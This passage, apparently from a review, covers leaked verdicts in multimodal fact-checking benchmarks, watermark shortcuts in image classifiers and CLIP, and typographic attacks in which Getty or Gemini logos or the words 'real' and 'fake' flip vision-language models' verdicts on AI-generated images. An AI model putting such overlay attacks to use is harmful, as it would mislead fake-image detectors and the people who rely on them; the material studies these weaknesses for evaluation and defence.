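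### How other datasets handle stamps and leaked verdicts

Stamped images can be removed from a test by hand as well as by searching for words in the image. For *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) collected 4,982 images from 22 fact-checking organisations and manually removed any article whose image carried a fact-checker's annotation. Their example is a red cross, which a keyword search would miss. They do not report how many articles they removed.

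Rothermel and colleagues try to avoid stamped copies. Their VeriTaS benchmark takes images and videos from the original social media post if possible, from an archived copy of the post if not, and from the fact-checker's article as a last resort. They explain that media in articles often contain annotations or edits. This seems the soundest approach, because it shows the model the picture as people first saw it. But a stamped image can still get into the benchmark when no better copy exists.

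Filtering by file name is much weaker. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022), which introduced the Mocheg dataset, removed images smaller than 400 by 400 pixels and images whose file names contained words such as "logo", "banner", "rating-false" or "rating-true". This probably removes the rating icons that a website displays beside an article, but it would miss a photograph with an ordinary file name and "FALSE" printed across it. Stamps in Mocheg would also contaminate the evidence rather than the claim, because the dataset supplies images as evidence about a written claim and does not include the picture from the original post.

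The wording of a claim can also leak the verdict. A fact-checker might summarise a rumour as "a photograph purportedly showing a shark on a motorway", where "purportedly" reveals that the claim is false. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite claims without such words, while Rothermel and colleagues discard claims that expose the verdict. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so Geng and colleagues generated true ones from the facts about each image to balance their test. This may create another leak, because the generated claims average 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real ones, and a trained model could exploit the difference. Geng and colleagues therefore advise against training on the balanced version.

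Rothermel and colleagues balance VeriTaS in a similar way, by correcting the text of false claims and keeping the same picture. If a stamp slips through, a photograph marked "FALSE" could end up beside a corrected, true claim, and a model that copied the stamp would get the answer wrong. On RW-Post, the same stamp could raise the model's score.

Geng and colleagues also compare earlier datasets by whether the retrieved evidence leaks the answer. They mark VERITE (1,000 claims) as leaking and AVerImaTeC (1,297 claims) as not leaking. Datasets usually prevent this leakage by excluding fact-checkers' pages and anything published after the claim. These ratings cover web evidence, not whether the test images in either dataset carry stamps.

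A model can also reach the correct verdict without a stamp, because its training data may include the fact-checker's article. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models without web search on claims from 2020 to early 2026, average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 once the claims were newer than the models' training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Even with stamps removed, a model that has memorized a famous hoax may explain its verdict by pointing to something visible in the picture.

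### How people rated the explanations

A correct verdict can come with a poor explanation, so Xu and colleagues had three annotators rate explanations for 40 randomly chosen RW-Post claims. For each claim, the annotators saw three explanations in random order without knowing their sources. Two were generated by AgentFact and LEMMA, an older system that also searches the web, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The third was the reference explanation, which GPT-4o had extracted from the Snopes article.

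The annotators gave each explanation 0 for no problem, 1 for a mild one and 2 for a severe one, on three criteria. Xu and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale on which 1 is best:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{rating}}{2}.$$

| Criterion | LEMMA | AgentFact | Reference from Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning follows from the evidence | 0.445 | 0.767 | 0.969 |
| Evidence is relevant and accurately used | 0.796 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
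| Verdict is justified | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.937 |

LEMMA's reasoning score of 0.445 corresponds to an average rating of 1.11, slightly worse than "mild". AgentFact's score of 0.767 corresponds to 0.47, about halfway between no problem and a mild one. The sample is only forty claims, but the 95% interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so AgentFact's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

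Both systems scored higher on evidence than on reasoning. LEMMA's evidence was usually relevant and accurately described, but its conclusions often did not follow from it. A reader who only checks that a cited source exists and is relevant would miss these errors in reasoning. Xu and colleagues do not rate explanations for correct and incorrect verdicts separately, so the table does not show how often a correct verdict came with a bad explanation.

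Xu and colleagues describe these ratings as a measure of faithfulness, but the annotators checked only whether the cited evidence supported the explanation. Determining whether that evidence produced the verdict requires a counterfactual test.

The circular explanation from the start of this section, "The image carries a fact-checker's label marking it as false", might even rate well on this scale, because it describes real evidence accurately and the verdict follows from it. The rating guidelines have no criterion for whether the model reached the verdict without relying on such a label. Good ratings therefore don't rule out label leakage, and a test of explanations needs images without such labels just as much as a test of accuracy does.

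The instructions for AgentFact's reasoning step forbid using the post itself as evidence. A model that obeyed would not cite a stamp on the post's image, but the stamp could still influence it. Another step compares the image with copies found online and estimates how likely tampering is. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 version, the instructions for that step list misleading text overlays among the signs of tampering. A stamped copy differs from the original by a text overlay, so the model might report that the image had been manipulated. The final explanation could then describe an authentic photograph as doctored without mentioning the stamp. Nobody has tested how often this would happen.

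### A correct verdict resting on a stock-photo page

The photograph of the 26 supposed politicians is a real case from RW-Post in which the explanation went wrong even though no stamp was involved. AgentFact correctly answered "false" and concluded that the image was "100% miscaptioned". Xu and colleagues show that it supported this answer with a Getty Images search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a Human Rights Watch text about China's anti-corruption campaign that did not mention the photograph.

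The page title is hardly evidence, because it describes a collection of 3,619 pictures and may not describe this one accurately. Even if it does, a politician awaiting execution is a death-row inmate, so the title fits the false claim about as well as it fits the truth, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Snopes also relied on Getty Images, but it used the original caption of this photograph. The caption describes a sentencing rally in the Chinese city of Wenzhou in April 2004 and identifies the people in the picture as convicted criminals. This directly contradicts the claim, and readers can check it. Both explanations could truthfully name Getty as a source, but only the one based on the caption explains why the claim is false.

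AgentFact's caption scoring probably contributed to the mistake. AgentFact runs a reverse image search, takes the text of the pages it finds, and asks the model to rate from 0 to 100 how badly the claim misdescribes the picture. The scoring guide puts "unrelated" and "strongly contradicts the claim" in the same 90 to 100 band, so a page with no useful information about the photograph can get the same score as a page that refutes the claim.

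In a second case, the same habit produced a wrong verdict. The claim, which was true, was that a photograph genuinely showed Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at the Live Aid concert in 1985. AgentFact found one page about McCartney's performance and another about the performance by Bono's band, U2, but no text documenting the three together, and answered "false". Snopes had used a video of Bono and Mercury singing into one microphone, along with archive photographs that included McCartney. AgentFact's instructions state that absence of evidence does not imply falsity.

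In both cases AgentFact found no support for the claim and therefore judged it false. Because about 64% of the claims in the test are false, this method will often give the right answer, and an accuracy score would not distinguish it from real checking. Xu and colleagues report similar patterns in other cases but give no count, so it is unclear how much of AgentFact's accuracy comes from this method.

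A reader might well find "Getty Images lists this as a stock photo" more convincing than a bare "false". The annotators' ratings cannot settle this, because they measured the quality of explanations, not how far people believed them. Rothermel and colleagues cite 2012 work by Newman and colleagues showing that people find information with pictures more credible than text alone. Pointing to something visible plausibly has a similar effect, but that finding concerns pictures attached to claims, and a logo or stamp cited in an explanation may work differently. A sound test would be to randomly assign readers to see the same wrong verdict with or without a reference to a visible mark, and then ask them how much they trusted it.

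## How models learn to rely on watermarks

The best-known case of a model relying on a watermark predates VLMs and involves the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Researchers used the collection for years to compare image classifiers on 20 classes, such as "car", "boat" and "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the pictures were downloaded automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse images had the watermark, at the bottom or in the bottom left corner, yet nobody had noticed it for almost a decade.

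*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study by much the same group, compared two classifiers on these photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the small patches of edges and texture in an image. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Across all 20 classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72.1%, against 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier. On horses the two were almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older method, and it was impossible to tell from the scores why the older method did so well there.

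### Finding the watermark with heatmaps

A relevance heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's score for a class. Bach and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and works backwards. At each layer, a unit's relevance $R_j$ goes to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j,$$

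where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, they get 6 and 2. Apart from small numerical corrections, no relevance appears or disappears along the way, so the values for all the pixels add up to the original score.

Bach and colleagues tested whether the relevance maps for Fisher vectors marked regions that affected the classifier's score. When they scrambled the regions with the highest relevance first, the score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order.

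On a horse photograph with a watermark, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited out the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse".

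These edits are counterfactual tests, which are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show how the classifier's answer changes when only the mark is changed. But Lapuschkin and colleagues show them on only a handful of images and do not report how many watermarked horses the classifier would have missed without the mark. The average heatmap over many horse pictures is also hot in that corner, so the examples are probably typical.

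Lapuschkin and colleagues called this a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that took his answers from the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hiding the face exposed his shortcut, just as editing out the watermark exposed the classifier's. Ordinary testing had missed both shortcuts because the cue was always present.

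Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. The Fisher vector heatmaps for horses fell into four groups: a horse and rider, a watermark in upright pictures, a watermark in wide pictures, and hurdles or other show-jumping equipment. The neural network had ignored the watermark, but the same procedure showed that it used another shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added to make their pictures square.

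### Why training rewards a watermark

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The loss depends only on the answers, so training can lead the classifier to use any feature that improves them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set holds 100 horse photographs and 100 others, and that 20 of the horses and none of the others have a watermark. From shapes alone, the classifier gives every horse photograph a 70% probability of "horse" and every other photograph 30%. Now add a weight $w$ for the watermark, starting at zero. With the usual logistic loss, the slope of the total loss $L$ with respect to this weight is

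$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{\text{marked images}} (p - y),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of "horse" and $y$ is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else. The 20 marked horses give a slope of 20 × (0.7 − 1) = −6. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss, so training raises it. If 20 of the other photographs had the watermark as well, they would add 20 × 0.3 = 6, the slope would be zero and the weight would stay where it was.

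At a weight of 3, the probability of "horse" for a watermarked horse rises from 70% to 98%, and the average loss over the horse photographs falls from 0.357 to 0.290. The number of correct answers doesn't change, because the model already classified every photograph correctly. A test set with the same watermarks would therefore show no difference in accuracy. But the model now gives a car with the watermark a 90% probability of being a horse.

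The same formula would apply to a weight for ears or hooves, and nothing in it distinguishes parts of the animal from the watermark. The watermark is even easier to learn, because horses vary in colour, pose and distance while a watermark has the same lettering in much the same place.

The design of the Fisher vector classifier probably made this worse. It summarises the whole image and then seven smaller areas, each with its own weights, so a mark that always appears in one corner has a set of weights almost to itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network avoided this problem because it had already learned what such animals look like from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. That is plausible, but the two models were also trained on different editions of PASCAL VOC. The network's final training used the 2012 edition and the Fisher vector classifier used the 2007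 edition, so the watermark may not have been equally common in both.

When a mark correlates with a class in the training data, a model may or may not learn to rely on it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) ran ten experiments with handwritten digits. In each, they coloured 20% of the images of one digit, left all the other images white and trained a small network. Every network scored 98% to 99% on ordinary test images. When Anders and colleagues coloured all the test images, accuracy fell below 30% for the networks whose coloured digit had been 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9. The networks for 2 and 4 had hardly learned the colour. The share of coloured images was the same in every experiment, so it does not by itself predict how much a model will rely on a mark.

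The shortcut is reliable enough that some researchers have proposed using it on purpose. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes blending a visible number into every training image, with a different number for each class. A network trained on these images can score well by reading the numbers and may learn little about the objects.

### Chinese characters in ImageNet

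Many ImageNet photographs in the class "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that a domain name or timestamp also often appears in the bottom right corner. Anders and colleagues found that VGG-16, a widely used network, treated the characters as evidence for "carton". With the characters pasted on every validation image, an ordinary version of the network did clearly worse than a version they had retrained to ignore the characters.

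Text in an image also affects classes other than "carton". Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added a random string of seven characters at a random position in each of 998 ImageNet pictures and compared how 20 networks responded to the marked and unmarked versions. They tested Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and numerals separately. The classes that responded most to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. Chinese characters raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with writing. In some networks, many classes were sensitive to Chinese characters, including 285 of the 1,000 classes in GoogLeNet.

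A network that had memorised one seller's watermark would not have responded to a random string of seven characters in a new place, so these networks had learned something more general about how Chinese writing looks. But Bykov and colleagues measured changes in the score for a class, not in the final answer. For the effect on answers, they cite a 2022 measurement by Li and colleagues, in which see-through Chinese watermarks lowered accuracy on ImageNet's validation images by 10.6% on average.

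A watermark can affect a network's scores without deciding its answer, as one photograph of a safe shows. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the heatmap for the answer "safe" highlighted a band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues identified the 20 filters (small pattern detectors inside the network) that contributed most in that band and switched them off one after another. The network's confidence in the competing answers shifted, and they concluded that the filters had helped but had not decided the result. The network could still recognise the safe from other features.

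One of these filters also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. In other pictures it usefully detected a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web. The filter detects thin white strokes, which make up a faint watermark too. Such a network may have no separate "watermark detector", since the same part detects real features in other pictures.

Heatmaps can also exaggerate how much a mark matters. Anders and colleagues found a watermark in the bottom left corner of many garbage truck photographs, and the heatmaps showed strong relevance there. Yet accuracy barely changed when they pasted the watermark on every validation image. A mark can raise a class's score without changing the prediction, either because that class would have had the highest score anyway or because the increase is too small to give a wrong class the highest score.

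### Encoders that learn from captions

The classifiers discussed so far learned from class labels, and their shortcuts came from marks that appeared with particular labels. The encoders in many VLMs learn without class labels such as "garbage truck". CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trained on pictures and accompanying text from the internet. Its training makes the numbers for a picture similar to the numbers for its own text and different from those for other texts.

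Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether unsupervised image encoders pick up shortcuts. They compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone by matching different crops of the same picture. To explain why an encoder treats two images as similar, they adapted relevance propagation to map the matching regions instead of producing a single heatmap. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity relied on a logo in the lower left corner of both, while the other two encoders matched the trucks.

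Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder to distinguish eight kinds of truck and van, and tested it with and without a logo added to every image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row shows results for a network of the same design trained on class labels.

| Encoder | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
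| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |

CLIP was the most accurate model on the original images, but the only one to lose more than a point when the logo was added. The network trained with labels lost little, which fits what Anders and colleagues found for garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, so those parts very likely caused the drop.

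Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation is that text in a picture often helps CLIP with its training task. If a picture shows a shop front, the words on the sign may well appear in the caption, and an encoder that represents those words will match picture and caption more easily. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which match two crops of the same picture, get no such benefit. A corner logo may also fall outside one of the crops, although Kauffmann and colleagues do not test this. They conclude that the cause comes more from the way each encoder learns than from the data.

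The same sensitivity can do harm when the text is a note on a medical scan. Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology, treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because of text-like annotations on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy overall, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease whose images came from the more varied of the two data sources.

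Learning from captions may not always increase reliance on marks. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) reports a reduction. Each of five diagnoses had its own symbol. During training, 81% of the chest X-rays carried the symbols for the correct diagnoses, 9% carried the wrong ones and 10% carried none. The results may conflict because a radiologist has no reason to mention an arbitrary symbol in a report, while a web caption may well repeat a brand name. If so, learning from captions favours marks that help to predict the caption, including the logos of news agencies, stock libraries and AI companies. The encoder could also associate a logo with the subjects its captions usually mention, whatever a particular picture shows.

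### From encoders to models that write explanations

There is solid evidence that image classifiers can learn to rely on watermarks, and good evidence that at least one CLIP encoder is unusually sensitive to text. Applying these findings to VLMs that write explanations requires a further inference. Some of these VLMs inherit the sensitivity directly. For example, LLaVA-1.5, one of the open models tested on RW-Post, uses a CLIP encoder. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue from earlier work that neither larger models nor training without labels solves the problem. But the language model in a VLM may ignore what the encoder passes on, or use it sensibly.

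A chatbot may also have a better reason for using a watermark than the horse classifier did. The horse classifier had only the correlation between the mark and the label. A chatbot's training data includes text about Sora, so when it detects the logo and answers "AI-generated", it may be drawing on knowledge of what the logo means. That would be an ordinary inference from evidence, not a Clever Hans effect. The horse case is a closer match for a VLM fine-tuned to detect fakes. If the fakes in its training set carry a generator's logo and the real photographs don't, the loss rewards logo detection even if the model has no information about what the logo is.

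Three further explanations for why VLMs lean on marks are plausible, but for now they are hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that training VLMs to read text in images leads them to give text extra weight. VLMs can read marks, as Grok did with the word "Sora" and as Xu and colleagues' stamp filter requires, but this doesn't show that they give the text too much weight. The chatbots NewsGuard tested usually recognised fakes with the watermark and missed them without it. That result fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well if the watermark was the best evidence in the frame, in which case a careful person would rely on it too.

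VLMs may also rely on watermarks because they prefer text to what the picture shows when the two conflict. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a purple shape red once marks on the image endorsed that answer. This is a single case, however, and the marks recommended an answer instead of just displaying a word, so the model may have deferred to an apparent hint and not to text as such. Overlay experiments that put a wrong but neutral word on an image can separate these possibilities.

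The last hypothesis is that marks are easy to put into words. A watermark can be named and located in a few words, while a slight mismatch between two shadows takes a sentence or more to describe. Features inside a network don't come with names, so Achtibat and colleagues had to study sets of example images before they could describe their filter as detecting white strokes in written characters. If this hypothesis is right, it explains why models cite marks, but not why marks change verdicts. It also predicts that models will often cite marks that didn't affect their verdicts. Kim and colleagues' study of faces is compatible with this, since the models there cited whatever suited their verdict, but it concerned skin and lighting, not logos.

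### What a heatmap leaves out

Heatmaps for VLMs would not settle these questions, because a heatmap shows where in the image a model is sensitive but not what it detected there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a woodpecker called the northern flicker, where the heatmap highlights the head but doesn't show whether the model used the colour or the shape of the markings. A highlighted logo is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may have responded to the text of the name, the typical look of a broadcaster's graphic, or sharp white edges.

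People also misread heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from different explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, a common method, participants were right 53.7% of the time when the border had affected the prediction and 49.7% when it had not, about as often as if they had guessed. These participants were also the most confident in their answers. With Achtibat and colleagues' own method, which adds example images for each feature, participants were right 89.1% and 72.6% of the time. Someone investigating a new model would not know which artefact to look for, as all these participants did.

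Bender and colleagues point out that heatmaps cannot highlight the absence of a feature. Models can rely on the absence of a mark, though, and Bykov and colleagues found ImageNet classes whose scores rose when Chinese characters were missing. A chatbot that calls a video authentic because it has no watermark is also relying on an absence, so a heatmap could not highlight its evidence.

Heatmaps are also harder to interpret for written answers. A classifier has one score per class to trace back, but a VLM assigns a probability to every token it writes, and each token can have its own heatmap. The map for the word "fake" shows which regions supported the verdict. The map for the word "watermark", later in the same answer, will probably highlight the watermark whether or not it influenced the verdict, because the model has to detect a watermark to name it correctly. If the map for "fake" highlights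 the watermark and the explanation mentions only the lighting, there is reason to suspect that the watermark silently influenced the verdict. As with the horses, confirming this requires removing the watermark and asking the model again.

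## Experiments that add or remove a logo or label

Removing the watermark from a horse picture and rerunning the classifier is a counterfactual test on a single image. An overlay experiment does this kind of test on hundreds or thousands of images, adding one mark to each.

The usual result is a change rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{\text{images judged correctly without the mark but wrongly with it}}{\text{images judged correctly without the mark}}.$$

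Only images that the model judged correctly before the mark was added count toward the results. If a model already calls a generated picture real, a mark that suggests authenticity can't have caused that error.

Any overlay can change some verdicts for reasons unrelated to its meaning. It may hide part of the picture or make it look edited, or the model may answer differently the second time. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) warns that pasting objects straight onto a photograph can lead models to write that it "might be a composite or edited photo". In a test of authenticity, that remark could produce the answer "fake" whatever the mark was. Experimenters therefore also put a neutral overlay, such as two unrelated words, on the same images. They estimate how much the mark's content contributed by comparing how often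 the mark and the neutral overlay change the verdict.

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check for errors caused by a mark covering part of the image. The researchers put a blank patch where the mark would go and discarded every image that the model then got wrong. The tasks included guessing a person's age and the country where a photograph was taken. The logo of a company called "Japan Cloud" was among the graphics that made models more likely to answer "Japan". Text misled the models most, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without any. Success rates reached 90%, but the researchers had searched a large web collection for the most misleading marks, so an ordinary logo would probably mislead models less often. They tested CLIP, a similar encoder called SigLIP, and LLaVA, which are all old models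 now.

### Getty and Gemini logos on the wrong images

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, applied the method to detecting AI-generated images. They put a Getty Images logo on generated images to suggest a photograph, and a Gemini logo on photographs to suggest a generated image. They also tried the words "real" and "fake", and used a pair of random words, such as "piano basket", as the neutral overlay.

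The tests covered seven detectors. Three are VLMs trained to spot generated images (Ivy-xDetector, Veritas++ and BusterX++), two are general-purpose open models (Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.6V-Flash), and two are commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5). The images came from two public collections, GenImage (909 real and 1,000 fake) and Ivy-Fake (1,250 of each). The table gives the percentage change rates for the commercial models on GenImage.

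| Verdict changes from | Overlay | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake" to "real" | Getty Images logo | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| | The word "real" | 51.1 | 29.8 |
| | Random words | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| "Real" to "fake" | Gemini logo | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| | The word "fake" | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| | Random words | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Random words changed at most about 6% of the verdicts, even though they also hide detail, make the image look edited and are subject to ordinary variation between runs. Most of the effect of the logos and labels must therefore come from what they are or mean.

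Ivy-Fake gave similar results. The Getty logo changed 46.0% of GPT-5.4's correct "fake" verdicts and 31.8% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 3.9% and 6.9% for random words. The Gemini logo changed 41.4% and 30.8% of their correct "real" verdicts, compared with 6.7% and 8.9% for random words. Logos had more effect than plain words in every GenImage comparison for these two models, but on Ivy-Fake, plain words had more effect on Sonnet 5. The word "fake" changed about 61% of its correct "real" verdicts, about twice as many as the Gemini logo.

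The results for plain words support the hypothesis that VLMs give writing extra weight when it conflicts with the picture. The word "real" has no stated source and is not evidence of authenticity, yet adding it changed half of GPT-5.4's correct "fake" verdicts. But "real" was one of the two answers the question offered ("Is this image real or fake?"), so the models may have treated it as a hint. A word that implies authenticity without matching an answer, such as "photograph", would be a better test.

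The effect on other detectors depended on the mark. On GenImage, when GLM answered without reasoning, the Gemini logo changed only 2.8% of its correct "real" verdicts, compared with 8.8% for random words and 82.0% for the word "fake". GLM may not associate the logo with image generation, much as Grok mistook "Sora" for a broadcaster. The Gemini logo also had little effect on Ivy-xDetector, but the Getty logo changed 69.7% of its correct "fake" verdicts on Ivy-Fake. Random words changed 21.5% of those verdicts, so a test without this neutral overlay would overstate the logo's effect.

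These rates measure how much a model relies on a logo, not whether its judgement is bad. A Gemini logo is usually good evidence that an image is AI-generated, but Lee and colleagues put it only on real photographs, so a model that trusted it was bound to be wrong. However, the Getty logo, which is weaker evidence, changed more of GPT-5.4's verdicts.

The Getty logo consists of the company's name, and Lee and colleagues did not test the same name in ordinary type. The change could therefore come from the name, the familiar design or both. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examines how far VLMs trust news outlets, uses a method that could separate the two effects. It presents the same article with no masthead, an invented masthead, the outlet's name as plain text, or its real logo. Comparing the results for the plain name and the real logo shows what the design adds. An invented logo would also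 be a closer neutral comparison than the "piano basket" overlay, because it would look like a brand without referring to a known one.

### Most verdicts were "real" to begin with

Without any overlay, GPT-5.4 recognised 97.7% of the real GenImage photographs but 53.8% of the fakes. Sonnet 5 recognised 98.8% of the real photographs and 32.9% of the fakes. On Ivy-Fake, GPT-5.4 recognised 48.7% of the fakes and Sonnet 5 recognised 41.8%. Both models answered "real" far too often, so they accepted many fakes even when no logo had been added.

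The Getty results on GenImage therefore rest on 538 fakes that GPT-5.4 had identified correctly and 329 that Sonnet 5 had. The logo changed 317 of GPT-5.4's verdicts (58.9%) and 125 of Sonnet 5's (38.0%), which left at most 221 and 204 correct. These totals are similar despite the gap in change rates. Sonnet 5 started with fewer correct verdicts, and they may have been about more obvious fakes, so its lower change rate may overstate its resistance to the logo.

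A change rate also depends on how close the original verdicts were to the threshold between "real" and "fake". In an invented example, a logo divides the odds that an image is fake by four. A "fake" verdict at odds of 3 to 1 then changes to "real", but one at 10 to 1 stays "fake". A model that leans towards "real" probably reaches many of its "fake" verdicts by a narrow margin, which makes them easy to reverse. This may partly explain why the Getty logo affected GPT-5.4 more than the Gemini logo did, even though the Getty logo is weaker evidence.

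*Brand-as-Memory* avoids this problem by measuring the model's scores directly. Its question is whether a page is a credible news source, and its measure is

$$\text{cred}(x) = z_{\text{Yes}}(x) - z_{\text{No}}(x),$$

where $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ are the model's raw scores for answering "Yes" and "No" about the page $x$. This measure registers a logo's influence even when the answer stays the same. The same calculation for "fake" and "real" would show how hard each logo pushes, separately from how many verdicts it tips. It requires access to the scores, which researchers have for open models but often not for commercial ones.

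### Reasoning before the verdict

BusterX++, Qwen3.8 and GLM can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Lee and colleagues made 48 comparisons between the two modes, covering each model, four kinds of overlay (logos, plain labels and two other kinds of text), both directions and both image collections. The change rate was higher in reasoning mode in 42 of them. The comparisons did not include the commercial models.

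The logo results alone, in per cent, are as follows. Each cell gives the rate for direct answers and then for reasoning.

| Model | Gemini logo, Ivy-Fake | Gemini logo, GenImage | Getty logo, Ivy-Fake | Getty logo, GenImage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BusterX++ | 9.8 → 42.9 | 14.7 → 35.2 | 23.1 → 43.2 | 17.0 → 24.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 48.4 → 74.8 | 52.2 → 75.4 | 27.0 → 45.6 | 49.9 → 26.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 3.5 → 6.3 | 2.8 → 3.4 | 4.7 → 4.7 | 17.9 → 31.0 |

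Reasoning mode had the higher rate in 20 of 24 comparisons for logos and plain labels together, but in only 7 of 12 for random words. Reasoning therefore seems to increase the effect of meaningful marks more consistently than the effect of overlays in general.

The count of 42 makes the results look somewhat more consistent than they are. On Ivy-Fake, the Getty logo changed 23 of GLM's verdicts in each mode, and the word "real" changed 29 in each. Both comparisons count as higher for reasoning only because GLM started with six fewer correct verdicts in that mode. The large increases come from BusterX++ and Qwen3.8.

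The two modes also start from different sets of correctly judged images. Reasoning made BusterX++ and Qwen3.8 more likely to answer "fake", even without an overlay. On Ivy-Fake, for example, Qwen3.8's accuracy on real photographs fell from 93.0% to 77.4% with reasoning. A model with this tendency is more easily swayed by a Gemini logo into calling a photograph fake. The tendency could also explain why the Getty logo had less effect on Qwen3.8's reasoning mode on GenImage. It can't explain why reasoning made both models more likely to follow the Getty logo on Ivy-Fake, since that logo sways them towards "real".

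Some sample explanations from reasoning mode cited the added text as evidence for the verdict. Others dismissed a claim of authenticity as misleading but accepted text that implied AI generation. So a model can read a mark and still reject it. Lee and colleagues give only examples and don't count how often each response occurred.

### Why more reasoning might hurt

Lee and colleagues write that their experiments do not fully explain the difference between the modes. One possible explanation is that the model puts the mark into words while reasoning and then uses those words when it answers. Bae and colleagues found something similar with distracting objects. They took 4,050 photographs of animals, vehicles and musical instruments and inserted up to four objects that might suggest a wrong answer, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle. They then had four reasoning VLMs name the main object.

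Extra objects lowered accuracy and changed the content of the reasoning, but didn't make it much longer. In tests of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with objects that suggested a wrong class, accuracy stayed above 97% when less than a fifth of the visual details in the reasoning described the added objects, but fell almost to zero when more than half did.

That correlation could arise if the model reaches a wrong answer first and then describes whatever supports it. Bae and colleagues therefore blocked the model from using particular words of its reasoning when it produced the answer. Blocking the words about added objects raised accuracy, and blocking those about the main object lowered it, so the words affected the answer. Reasoning that discusses a Getty logo at length could affect the answer in the same way. But Bae and colleagues did not compare answers given after reasoning with answers given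 directly, and class names written on the photographs had a smaller effect than the added objects.

Another possible explanation is that reasoning draws attention away from the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL versions they were built from. On all five benchmarks, the reasoning models made more errors about what the images showed. They also gave less attention (the weight a model puts on each token when producing the next) to the visual tokens, and longer reasoning reduced that attention further. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports the same shift from visual tokens to text.

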